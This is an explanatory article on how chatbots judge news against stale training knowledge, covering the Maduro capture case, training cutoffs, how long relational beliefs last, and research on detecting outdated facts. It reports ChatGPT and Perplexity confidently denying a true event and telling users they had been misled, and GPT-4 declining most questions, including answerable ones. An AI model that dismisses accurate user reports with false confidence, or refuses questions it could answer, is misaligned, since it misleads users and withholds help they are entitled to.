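# How language models judge new reports by outdated beliefs about alliances, relationships and institutions

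## A fixed picture of the world meets the news

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of what it can state about the world, including who governs a country, which states are allies and which institutions exist, comes from a huge body of text that ends at some date. Because the model is not updated as the world changes after that date, some of its beliefs become stale, meaning that they were once true but no longer are. ("Belief" here means only a statement that the model produces or relies on when it answers, whether or not models believe things as people do.) When a model receives a true report that contradicts a stale belief, its answer sometimes treats the report as true and sometimes as a mistake, a hoax or fiction.

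### One question, four chatbots

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and flew him out of the country. According to The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026), they took him and his wife from their home on a military base after months of growing American pressure.

A little before nine that morning, Eastern time, the technology magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* excerpts Wired's account. Wired used the free, default version of each chatbot, since most people use that version. It also asked Perplexity, a search service built on language models, which advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers to any question".

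Two of the four got it wrong. ChatGPT began with "That didn't happen", denied both the invasion and the capture, and added that "Maduro is still in power in Venezuela". It explained the user's supposed confusion by saying that tensions between the two countries were real and that sensational headlines or social media misinformation could make sanctions and criminal charges look like military action. Perplexity rejected the premise of the question, stated that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and attributed any claims to the contrary to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

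The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted the same day, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, that Claude and Gemini handled the question well. Gemini immediately gave a correct answer from search results. Claude first said it had no information about any such event, then ran a web search and answered from the results. Claude's reply is the most informative of the four because Claude started out as ignorant of the raid as ChatGPT, which shows that a chatbot did not have to deny the raid just because it didn't know about it.

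The two chatbots that failed had some reason for caution. A "why" question assumes that its event happened, and a chatbot that never challenged a premise would supply reasons for invasions that never took place. Fake pictures were also circulating. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, dealt with viral pictures of Maduro under armed guard at an airfield, and a watermark detector showed that Google's AI tools had made some of them. The fact-checkers treated the pictures as forgeries but accepted that the operation had happened, because the White House had confirmed it. In ChatGPT's reply, however, the existence of misinformation about Venezuela became a reason to doubt that anything had happened there. The reply also denied the capture, so it was wrong regardless of whether a raid amounts to an "invasion",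 a point some Slashdot commenters debated.

### Why a chatbot that can search does not always search

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", reasoning that a model's knowledge stops where its training data ends. For the version of ChatGPT it had tested, the data ended in September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University rejected this explanation in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

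In a small experiment on 5 January, two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT Wired's question again. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so old training data alone probably doesn't explain the wrong answer on 3 January. The Tow Center concluded that the difference was whether the product ran a search.

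Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so most platforms do not search for every question. An automated routing system decides whether to search based on signals in the question and the surrounding conversation. The companies do not disclose how this works, and it probably changes all the time. The Tow Center suggests that the system may wrongly treat the model's training data as sufficient for a question that needs current information. A question about a head of state seems especially prone to this error. The training data will have named Maduro as president many times, so the question resembles one the model can already answer. If the routing failed this way, the outdated belief both supplied the wrong answer and made the search that would have corrected it seem unnecessary.

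Perplexity's explanation suggests something similar. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to spend less computation on the question, and so perhaps to answer from old data. Dwyer's phrase doesn't specify what triggered the flag, but if it was simply how unlikely the claim seemed, the system had in effect judged the report false before looking anything up.

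The Tow Center's evidence comes from repeating one question to one product. Marcus found the error gone a couple of hours after reading about it and guessed that OpenAI had patched it by hand. Several Slashdot commenters also got up-to-date answers that afternoon. An outside observer could not tell a manual patch from a router reacting to a flood of news stories, or from chance variation between runs. So the conclusion that training data cannot be the whole explanation seems solid, while erratic routing is the most likely of several possible explanations. Reputable outlets had already reported the capture when Wired asked the chatbots about it, and two of the four found the reports, so the news was not too recent to find.

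Routing also doesn't explain the chatbots' confidence. A chatbot that skips the search can still tell the user that its information ends in September 2024. The Tow Center objected to the confidence in particular, because the replies told users who had the news right that somebody had misled them. If anything, it was too generous to Perplexity, whose answer it called technically accurate because of the words "as of late 2025". Those words date only the claim that Maduro is president, while the answer also said flatly, and without a date, that there had been no invasion.

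Wired advised readers to remember that chatbots are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center replied that the blame lies with the companies, because users cannot see or control the signals that determine whether a chatbot searches the web. It argued that a company has shipped a defective product if it advertises live search and then fails to run one on a plain question about current events. That is hard to dispute, since OpenAI promises in its own marketing that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask".

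### Where the picture comes from

The way developers build these systems helps explain the failure. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes a process that developers have largely converged on. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer gathers an enormous amount of general text, much of it from the internet, and has the model predict how each passage continues. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts one by one; a model learns to complete "the president of Venezuela is" with "Nicolás Maduro" because a great many documents do. A middle stage adds smaller amounts of high-quality material in particular fields and improves abilities such as handling long texts.

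*Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant. According to Shankar, it shapes the assistant's personality, reasoning and use of tools such as web search. Anthropic (2026) describes the same sequence of pretraining and "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, using a mixture of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

Pretraining explains only part of the Maduro episode. It supplies most of a model's knowledge, but post-training and the product built around the model largely determine whether the model admits ignorance, uses the search tool or corrects the user. Two models with the same gap in their knowledge can therefore handle that gap very differently.

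The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Coverage thins out before that date, because people keep writing about events for years and much of what will be written about the last few months does not yet exist when the data is collected. Anthropic's documentation accordingly distinguishes a "reliable-knowledge" cutoff from a "training-data" cutoff for each model.

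A model's *stored knowledge* is what it can state from its weights alone. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge. It does not change in ordinary use because the weights do not change. All other information has to reach the model through its *context*, the text available to it when it produces an answer. The context includes the user's message and the conversation so far. It usually also includes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the developer or operator puts before the user's words. The system prompt can also include information such as today's date.

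Web search also works through the context. The model, or a routing system in front of it, issues a query, ordinary software fetches some pages, and the model writes its answer with the text of those pages in its context. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation, and it leaves the weights unchanged. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), a running list of model dates, notes that a model does not learn from searching but uses the pages for one answer, and that a new conversation starts again from the old cutoff. A chatbot that correctly explained Maduro's capture at noon could therefore deny it to another user at one o'clock if no search took place the second time.

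A chatbot's answer can draw on stored knowledge, which is broad but fixed, and on context, which can be current but contains only what a person or program has supplied. When the two conflict, models sometimes rely on stored knowledge, even after a search has found the right page.

### How old the picture is in late 2026

Developers publish cutoffs for many of their models. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of its current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family.

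| Model | Published cutoff | Age of the picture in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | about 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | about 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, at best | March 2026 | about 8 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in some domains | January 2025 | about 22 months |

Google's warning deserves attention because the same model may be up to date on one subject and more than a year behind on another, and the model card does not list which subjects are out of date. A single cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to whether the model's belief about a particular government or alliance is current.

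Every model is already behind on the day it comes out. By Jozefiak's dates, as checked in mid-September 2026, Claude Opus 5 appeared about two months after its cutoff, GPT-6 Astra about four months after, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about thirteen. The lag then grows for as long as people use the model, and developers keep older models available for a good while. Outsiders often cannot work out the lag at all. Jozefiak found a published cutoff for only ten of twenty current models, and for none of those from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. (The true count is at least eleven, since the list has no date for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Google's card does.)

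These pictures are much more recent than the one behind ChatGPT's denial, which was about fifteen months old. Wired's question would be a poor test of these models today because every headline cutoff in the table falls after 3 January 2026. Their training data therefore covers the period of the capture, except perhaps where Gemini's knowledge stops a year earlier. With a shorter lag, a model can miss fewer events, but it can always miss the newest ones.

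### Lacking a fact and arguing from an old one

Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, warns that its models "may not be aware of events" after their cutoffs. This lack of knowledge was only part of what went wrong on 3 January. A model whose training data ends in September 2024 has learned nothing about a raid in January 2026. If ChatGPT's reply had said only that, it would have been true, though unhelpful.

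The reply instead amounted to arguing that Maduro was president when the training data ended and the data contains no record of his removal, so he is still president, and the user's report is false and must have come from bad sources. The mistake is to conclude from the missing record that he is still president. Text that ends in September 2024 could not record a raid in January 2026 whether or not it took place, so the missing record is no evidence either way. The old fact does carry some weight, because most presidents who are in office one month are in office the next, and a sensible reader who heard a rumour of Maduro's capture would also have wanted confirmation. How much weight it deserves depends on how long ago the model's information stopped and how good the new evidence is.

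A model may believe that a certain person heads a country, that two states are allies, or that one body belongs to another. The belief was true at the model's training cutoff, but a later report implies that the relationship has ended. How strongly should the old belief count against the report, and how strongly does it count in the answers models actually give?

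## Relational beliefs and how fast they expire

How much an old belief should count against a new report depends partly on how long beliefs of that kind usually stay true. A model trained on text from 2024 can keep stating that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela with little risk, but its belief about who governs the country could become false at any time. Political scientists have measured how long alliances last and how long national leaders stay in office, and computer scientists have tried to predict how long individual facts stay true.

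### Two parties, a relation and a period

A *relational belief* is a belief that some relation holds between two parties during some period, and it becomes stale when that period ends. The parties may be people, states, companies or other bodies, and the relation may be "heads", "is an ally of", "is at war with", "owns" or "is part of". For example, "Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania" was true from January 2015 to January 2023. Most sentences of this kind leave out the dates, so a model can probably learn the pair of names more easily than the period.

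An office normally has one holder at a time, so news of a new governor implies that the old one has gone. But it is not always clear who holds power. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza), which presents a dataset of national leaders, treats Rafael Trujillo as the ruler of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, when he was not formally president. A company's new owner usually replaces the old one too (Sharp now owns Dynabook, the laptop maker that once belonged to Toshiba), although several owners can share a company.

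*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) defines an alliance as a formal written agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily. A state can have many allies at once, so news of a new ally does not show that an old one has gone, and a lapsed alliance need not have a successor. The start of an alliance is easy to date from the signatures, but the end is often hard to date. Leeds and Savun rely on what the governments declare and, where they find no declaration, infer an end from events such as a serious violation or a break in diplomatic relations. Kenya took no active part in the Somali-Ethiopian war of 1977–78 despite its defence pact with Ethiopia, but the two reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so Leeds and Savun count it as continuing.

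An institution's name or legal status can change while its other relations continue. In 1991 the Russian government committed to continuing all the Soviet Union's international agreements, whereas the Soviet government of 1917 had renounced all of Russia's alliances. People also keep using old names. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" as a sample question, more than two years after the company renamed itself X.

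### Outdated answers and invented ones

A model can name the wrong office-holder for reasons other than an outdated belief. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) distinguish these causes using Wikidata, a public database that records who held a position and when. They ask a model who held a position in a particular year and compare its answer with the record. They then classify the answer by whether the fact has changed since the model's training cutoff and whether the answer matches anyone who ever held the position. Their examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta whose cutoff they put at September 2022.

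| Category | Changed since cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Who coaches the football club PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
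| Confabulation | Yes | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

Toshiba, Tuchel and Wolf are all outdated answers, but only Wolf was still correct when the training data ended in September 2022. Tuchel, for example, had already left PSG by then.

The same answer can also fall into different categories for different models. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. If someone asks in 2026 who the coach is, the answer "B" is obsolete-current from a model with a 2022 cutoff but an anachronism from a model with a 2024 cutoff, because C had taken over before the second model's data ended.

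A confabulation is a false belief that matches nobody in the record and so, as far as the record shows, was never true. An answer can also get this label because of a gap in Wikidata or an unusual spelling of a name. A belief is missing when the model has no answer and declines to give one. Elbadry and colleagues label these refusals separately.

By their count, about 72% of six models' wrong answers about changed facts were confabulations, and the rest were stale. These were small models with patchy knowledge of football coaches and company chairs, so the share is weak evidence about the best current systems. Still, old training data doesn't explain every wrong answer about the present.

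### The arithmetic of expiry

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a relation which still holds will end. The simplest assumption is that this rate, written λ, never changes. In each short stretch of time the same fraction of the surviving relations then ends, and the chance that a given relation still holds after time t is

e^(−λt).

The average relation lasts 1/λ.

If a model's information is eighteen months old (t = 1.5 years), a relation with a hazard rate of 3% a year still holds with probability e^(−0.045) ≈ 0.96. At 25% a year, the probability is e^(−0.375) ≈ 0.69. Both rates are hypothetical.

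Small risks add up across many relations. At a risk of 10% a year, a single relation has a 0.86 chance of lasting the eighteen months. If ten such relations are independent, the chance that all of them last is 0.86^10, or about 0.22. So even when a model has good reason to trust each of its beliefs about a region, it shouldn't assume that all of them still hold.

Historical rates are not far from these. Leeds and Savun studied 304 alliances between pairs of states formed between 1816 and 1989. The 260 that ended before 2002 lasted 9.3 years on average. If alliances ended at a constant rate, that rate would be about 11% a year, and an alliance would have a 0.85 chance of surviving eighteen months. The true rate is somewhat lower, because the average leaves out 44 alliances that were still in force or had been replaced by new treaties with the same main obligations.

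Of those alliances, 105 ended because a member violated the terms or pulled out early, 47 ran their course, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. In the other 75, the partners changed their main obligations by replacing or amending the agreement, for example by swapping a promise to defend each other for a promise to consult. A model that still called these partners allies would often be right, and without these 75 cases the rate drops below 8% a year. The sample contains no multilateral alliances, so it gives no rate for NATO.

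Leaders turn over faster. In the Archigos data, which cover 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, the mean time in office is 1,523 days, a little over four years. This implies a hazard of about 24% a year and a 70% chance of lasting another eighteen months. Over the fifteen months between the end of ChatGPT's training data and the raid on Caracas, an average leader would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of losing office.

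Wikipedia's edit history shows how long wording lasts, not how long facts stay true. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports that an article's opening sentence has a median life of 46 days, compared with 3,740 days for an entry in the article's fact box. Editors often reword opening sentences when nothing in the world has changed.

### Why the simple formula fails

The leader data rule out a constant rate of leaving office. If every leader faced the same constant risk, a mean tenure of 1,523 days would imply a median of about 1,056, but the actual median is 729. The shortest 5% of tenures would last up to about eleven weeks, and the longest 5% would start at around twelve and a half years. The actual cutoffs are under three weeks and over sixteen years. Precarious leaders and entrenched ones evidently face very different risks of losing office.

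Because elections are scheduled, the chance that a leader with a fixed term leaves office may be tiny for years and then jump on a known day. Goemans and colleagues find a spike in tenures lasting about one year, and a peak that suggests many leaders serve one or two terms of three or four years.

The Pennsylvania example shows how wrong a constant rate can be. In September 2022 Tom Wolf was near the end of his second term as governor, and the state's constitution barred him from a third in a row. His successor was due to take office in January. A hazard of 24% a year would have given Wolf a 92% chance of still being governor four months after the model's cutoff. Anyone who knew the rules would have put the chance close to zero, so the information available at the cutoff was enough to show that "Wolf" was a bad answer for 2024.

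Alliances have timetables too. In Leeds and Savun's sample, 70% of the agreements set a fixed term or laid down conditions for ending them.

How fast a belief expires can also change with events. Piryani and colleagues call a question *stationary* if its answer changes at a steady pace and *non-stationary* if the pace depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them. Of their 4,031 questions, 1,121 are non-stationary, and language models did worse on those.

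For alliances, Leeds and Savun estimated how much particular events raise the hazard of an early end, meaning a violation or a renegotiation:

- A marked change in a member's political institutions raises it by 53%.
- A shift of more than 10% in a member's share of world power raises it by 88%.
- A large fall in the outside threat to a member raises it by 62%, though this result loses statistical significance when the threshold for "large" changes.
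- A new alliance with an outside state raises it by 226%. Leeds and Savun call this figure "probably misleading", and one plausible reason is that states look for new partners when an old alliance is already failing.

In their model the effects multiply, so a change of institutions together with a shift in power nearly triples the hazard.

The assumption of independence also fails because one change of government can alter many relations at once. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon alliances early when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one did, but such changes had no effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found the same pattern for votes at the United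 Nations and for economic sanctions, while trade became more likely to shift under both kinds of government. Rooney (2018), in *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, found that a rivalry between states also becomes much more likely to end when a leader's base of support changes.

As an extreme case, suppose that ten relations all last exactly as long as one government, which has a 10% hazard of falling each year. The chance that all ten survive eighteen months is 0.86, compared with 0.22 if each had the same hazard but ended independently. The chance that all ten end in that time is 0.14, compared with about three in a billion under independence. Somebody who assumed independence would therefore expect too many isolated changes and find a report of a wholesale realignment almost impossible to believe. Real cases lie between these extremes, since a new leader usually keeps most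 of the country's treaties.

### Predicting how long a particular fact will last

A better method would give each fact its own expected lifetime. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained a small language model to estimate how long facts stay true. They wrote each fact as a sentence, added the word "lasting" and a blank, and had the model estimate the missing length of time. The training data were dated facts from Wikidata and news sentences that mention durations. The estimate fell within three years of the truth for 65% of the changeable facts behind a set of real search queries, compared with 11% when always guessing the average duration. The mean error was still more than eight years because some estimates were far off.

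Zhang and Choi used these estimates to make question-answering systems less confident in answers that may have expired. They multiplied a system's confidence in an answer by the estimated probability that the fact would outlast the gap between training and question. That probability is the survival chance, with a learned estimate in place of e^(−λt).

They tested the method on 322 questions, using systems trained on answers from 2018 and scoring them against the correct answers for 2021. Nearly half the answers had changed by then. The accuracy of a system that answered from memory alone dropped from 36% to 17%. The discount cut its *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right, from 0.265 to 0.131.

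That gain is less impressive than it looks, because lowering the confidence of every answer by the same amount alone reduced the error to 0.180. The discount also did not help this system give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The estimates were more useful for deciding when to look something up. Zhang and Choi built a system that consulted an updated copy of Wikipedia only if the estimated chance that the fact had changed was at least 50%. It did so for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% right, slightly more than the 19.6% from consulting Wikipedia every time. GPT-4, which they also tested, declined to answer 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed. ChatGPT made the opposite error when it denied the Maduro raid, because it answered from outdated information.

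Zhang and Choi's method ignores how long a fact has already been true, a simplification that affects everything above. This would be harmless if the hazard were constant, because a relation that has lasted ten years would be no closer to its end than a new one. But it matters a great deal for fixed terms, since a president three years into a four-year term has one year left, not four. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this and suggest modelling periodic changes as future work.

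Language models have not been very good at estimating how long an answer will stay true when asked directly. Piryani and colleagues had models sort questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. Without worked examples, six open models picked the right class 29% to 40% of the time and came within one class 60% to 76% of the time. Another language model had supplied the reference labels, and human annotators agreed with only about three quarters of them, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1, on the easier task of judging whether a question's answer changes at all. A classifier trained for that task beat them all. The language models tested in both studies are now well behind the best available.

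### A signal of outdated knowledge inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues examined the models' *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text, instead of asking the models for an estimate. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. If a classifier this simple can tell two kinds of case apart, the hidden states must contain the relevant information in an accessible form.

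Their dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners, but no alliances or hostilities. They tested six models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. For each model, they labelled which answers had changed since its cutoff, trained a probe on 80% of the facts to predict these labels, and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about a fact on the same side of the split, so the probe could not succeed by memorising individual facts.

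They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The probe scored between 0.94 and 0.98 with all years included, but the year in the question could have raised these scores, since questions about 2025 are more likely to concern changed facts than questions about 2012. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested the probe again using only years after each model's cutoff, and got a lower but more reliable range of 0.80–0.93.

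Methods that use a model's confidence, its consistency, or an internal signal of whether its answer is correct averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 on the same task, hardly better than guessing. The models were more confident in 31% of their outdated ("stale-recall") answers than in the typical correct answer.

Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), however, found in *MuLan* that models are less confident about changeable relations, such as which team someone plays for, than about permanent ones, such as where someone was born. Elbadry and colleagues included only changeable relations, so this difference could not help in their study.

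In a simulation, a system could check only 20% of its answers against Wikidata. Using the probe to choose which answers to check caught 63% of the stale facts, compared with 45% when choosing by the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer and 20% when choosing at random. The effect on overall accuracy was smaller, 76.5% with the probe against 73.0% with uncertainty, partly because these models also made many mistakes unrelated to changing facts. Every check in the simulation returned the right answer, which a real search would not always do.

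### What the probe can and cannot detect

The training data contains little or nothing about changes after the cutoff, so the probe must be detecting something correlated with later change, probably which facts tend to change. Fierro and colleagues had already shown that hidden states contain this information. Their linear probes distinguished changeable relations from permanent ones with 74% to 89% accuracy, even for relations they weren't trained on.

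Elbadry and colleagues addressed this objection by building a rival predictor that does not use the model's internals. It counts how often a fact changed before the cutoff, converts the count to a yearly rate, and applies the constant-hazard formula. On the 92% of questions whose facts had changed before, the formula scored 0.709 and the probe 0.905. On the remaining questions the formula cannot rank the facts, but the probe scored 0.777. In the checking simulation, the formula caught 49% of the stale facts, more than any of the confidence-based methods.

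So the probe detects more than each fact's past rate of change. But a constant rate is a weak baseline, for the same reasons it failed for Tom Wolf. A model could have learned from text written before September 2022 that he was in his second term and could not run again. It could then represent his governorship as nearly over without any information about 2023. Another of the study's results fits this explanation. The probe did best, at 0.945, on the facts whose holders appear most often near a year or a word like "since" or "former" in a large public collection of training text, and worst, at 0.782, on those with the fewest such mentions.

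Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models with different cutoffs identical questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, so only the earlier model was out of date. The earlier model got the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. This is the strongest evidence against a simple "changeable facts" explanation, because the questions were the same and so the score must depend on more than the wording or the kind of fact.

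This still doesn't show that the earlier model registers the change. The earlier model was trained on text about a holder nearing the end of their tenure, while the later one was trained on text about a newly appointed holder who is likely to stay for a while. Each model also had its own probe, trained on labels from that model's cutoff, so the comparison mixes differences between the models with differences between the probes.

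The probe probably picks up a fairly rich estimate of how close a relation is to its end, based on terms of office, typical tenures and statements about the future in the training text. It would then be similar to Zhang and Choi's duration predictor, with the advantage of using the model's information about the particular case. A fair test would compare the probe with a predictor given the dates when each holder took office and when the term expires. If the probe were still much more accurate, its performance would need a less ordinary explanation.

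## How models perform on the world after their training data ends

*Temporal generalization* is how well a model performs on text and facts from after its training period. Performance usually declines gradually past that point, because language changes slowly and most facts stay true for more than a year or two.

The decline has three causes. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2018 is given a news story from April 2020. Some of the wording, such as "Covid-19", was not in its training data. The model also lacks newer facts, such as Boris Johnson becoming Britain's prime minister. Its expectations about what can happen are wrong too, so it would give a low probability to a report that most of the world's schools had closed.

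A news report can give a model words and facts it lacks. The report is less able to correct the model's wrong expectations, because the model may reject the report if it judges the events too improbable.

### Measuring surprise

*Perplexity* measures how much a text surprises a model. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came, the perplexity is

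exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Suppose a model gave four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the formula gives a perplexity of 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

Now suppose the second word is a minister's name, and a successor takes office after the training cutoff. The model gives the new name a probability of only 1/1024. The perplexity rises to 16, although the model predicts the other three words as well as before. (Real models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.)

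### Old training text against new

In 2021, researchers usually tested language models on text from the same years as the training data. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, argued that this practice overestimates how well models will do in use, on text written later.

One experiment compared two language models of the same design, trained on equal amounts of text. One model's training data ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. Both were tested on 24,000 other documents from those two years. On the largest news collection, the outdated model's perplexity (lower is better) was 21.3, which was 16% higher than the up-to-date model's 18.4. It was 6% higher on a smaller news collection and 8% higher on scientific abstracts.

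The gap also widened as the test articles got further from the end of the old training data. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the two models month by month, because a month with longer articles can raise any model's perplexity.

The average over all words understates how poorly an outdated model predicts some of them. Predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. The outdated model did badly on political names such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, whose positions had changed during the test period. For 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, including "Ardern" and "Novichok", its perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words.

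The outdated model predicted these new words much better after seeing them once in the same document. Its perplexity was about 695 on a word's first appearance and 76 on its second, as long as the first was still in the model's context. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute this drop to copying, so it shows that context helps the model predict unfamiliar words, but not that the model had learned who Ardern was.

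One test of missing facts used 438 questions of the form "Who is the [government role] of [country/state] in [month/year]?" The questions concerned 2019, and accuracy was substantially lower when the training data ended longer before that year. This drop did not appear in another test, which supplied the relevant article with each question about a 2009 news story. A model trained to the end of 2008 scored exactly the same as one trained to the end of 2009. However, one year is a short gap, and the answers were phrases that a model could copy from the article.

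A model 60% larger became outdated at the same rate, and by late 2019 a smaller, up-to-date model outperformed it. Both had under half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but even a much larger model cannot contain the names of officials appointed after its training data ends.

Models trained on social media text go out of date at a similar pace. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) updated a model with new Twitter posts every three months and kept each version. The version from early 2020 did 7.5% worse on posts from a year later and 13.68% worse on posts from late 2021, measured by a variant of perplexity for models that fill in blanks. The version from late 2021 scored almost the same on posts from both early 2020 and late 2021, so the later posts weren't simply harder.

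### Leaning toward the past or the recent

A model can also handle some periods within its training data better than others. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (*Is Your LLM Outdated?*, 2024) call a tilt toward older material *nostalgia bias* and a tilt toward newer material *neophilia bias*. They use *temporal degeneration* only for the decline in performance after a model's release.

Nostalgia bias, a model's tendency to score worse as text gets newer, was measured in bits per character. This is the sum of logarithms used to compute perplexity, divided by the number of characters in the text, so models can be compared even if they split text into tokens differently.

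Models showed more nostalgia on BBC news than on new Wikipedia pages. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify samples of both, it labelled 92% of the BBC items as recent and 98% of the Wikipedia items as historical. A 2017 Wikipedia page titled "History of India", for example, is new text about old facts, so it barely tests a model's knowledge of recent events.

Scientific papers showed the reverse problem. New ones suddenly became easier for the models to predict around March 2024, about when ChatGPT use peaked. Zhu and colleagues suspect that researchers had begun to write more like chatbots. If so, the wording of new papers was becoming more familiar to the models while the models' knowledge became more outdated, and perplexity alone cannot separate these two effects.

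They also divide past from future at each model's release date, which is too late because training data ends months earlier. Some of what looks like nostalgia may be a lack of data from the months in between.

### Why a model's knowledge can stop before its stated cutoff

Training data contains little about the last months before a cutoff, and old pages skew it further toward the past. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's *effective cutoff* for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that best matches the model.

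To find each model's effective cutoff, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the model's perplexity on every version. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity. The low point is often broad, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, the method dated their knowledge of Wikipedia to March 2020, the month the collection's copy of Wikipedia was made. The training data for another model, RedPajama, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the method dated the model's knowledge of those articles to 2019, about four years earlier.

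Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. First, new crawls of the web contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. FalconRW, whose developers had excluded wikipedia.org, still matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020. Second, developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses versions of a page that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can survive alongside a single new one.

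This affects relational beliefs because older versions of a page name the previous office-holder. A model can have read about a new prime minister and still name the previous one if it saw many more copies of the older page. Its belief is then out of date even though the change happened before its cutoff, as with the answer "Toshiba" for the owner of Dynabook.

### Finding the break with news questions

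Cheng's method needs the probabilities inside a model, which many companies do not reveal. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, needed only answers. (Verb tense offers another clue to a model's cutoff, since a model may describe later events as still to come.)

A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, and 1,713 were selected by hand. These were questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model was instructed not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

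Pęzik and colleagues put the grades in date order and used the PELT algorithm to look for dates when the average suddenly changes. PELT adds a break only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty, so it can find several breaks without counting every week of low grades as one.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Breaks found | Refusals after the last break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
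| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March and June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
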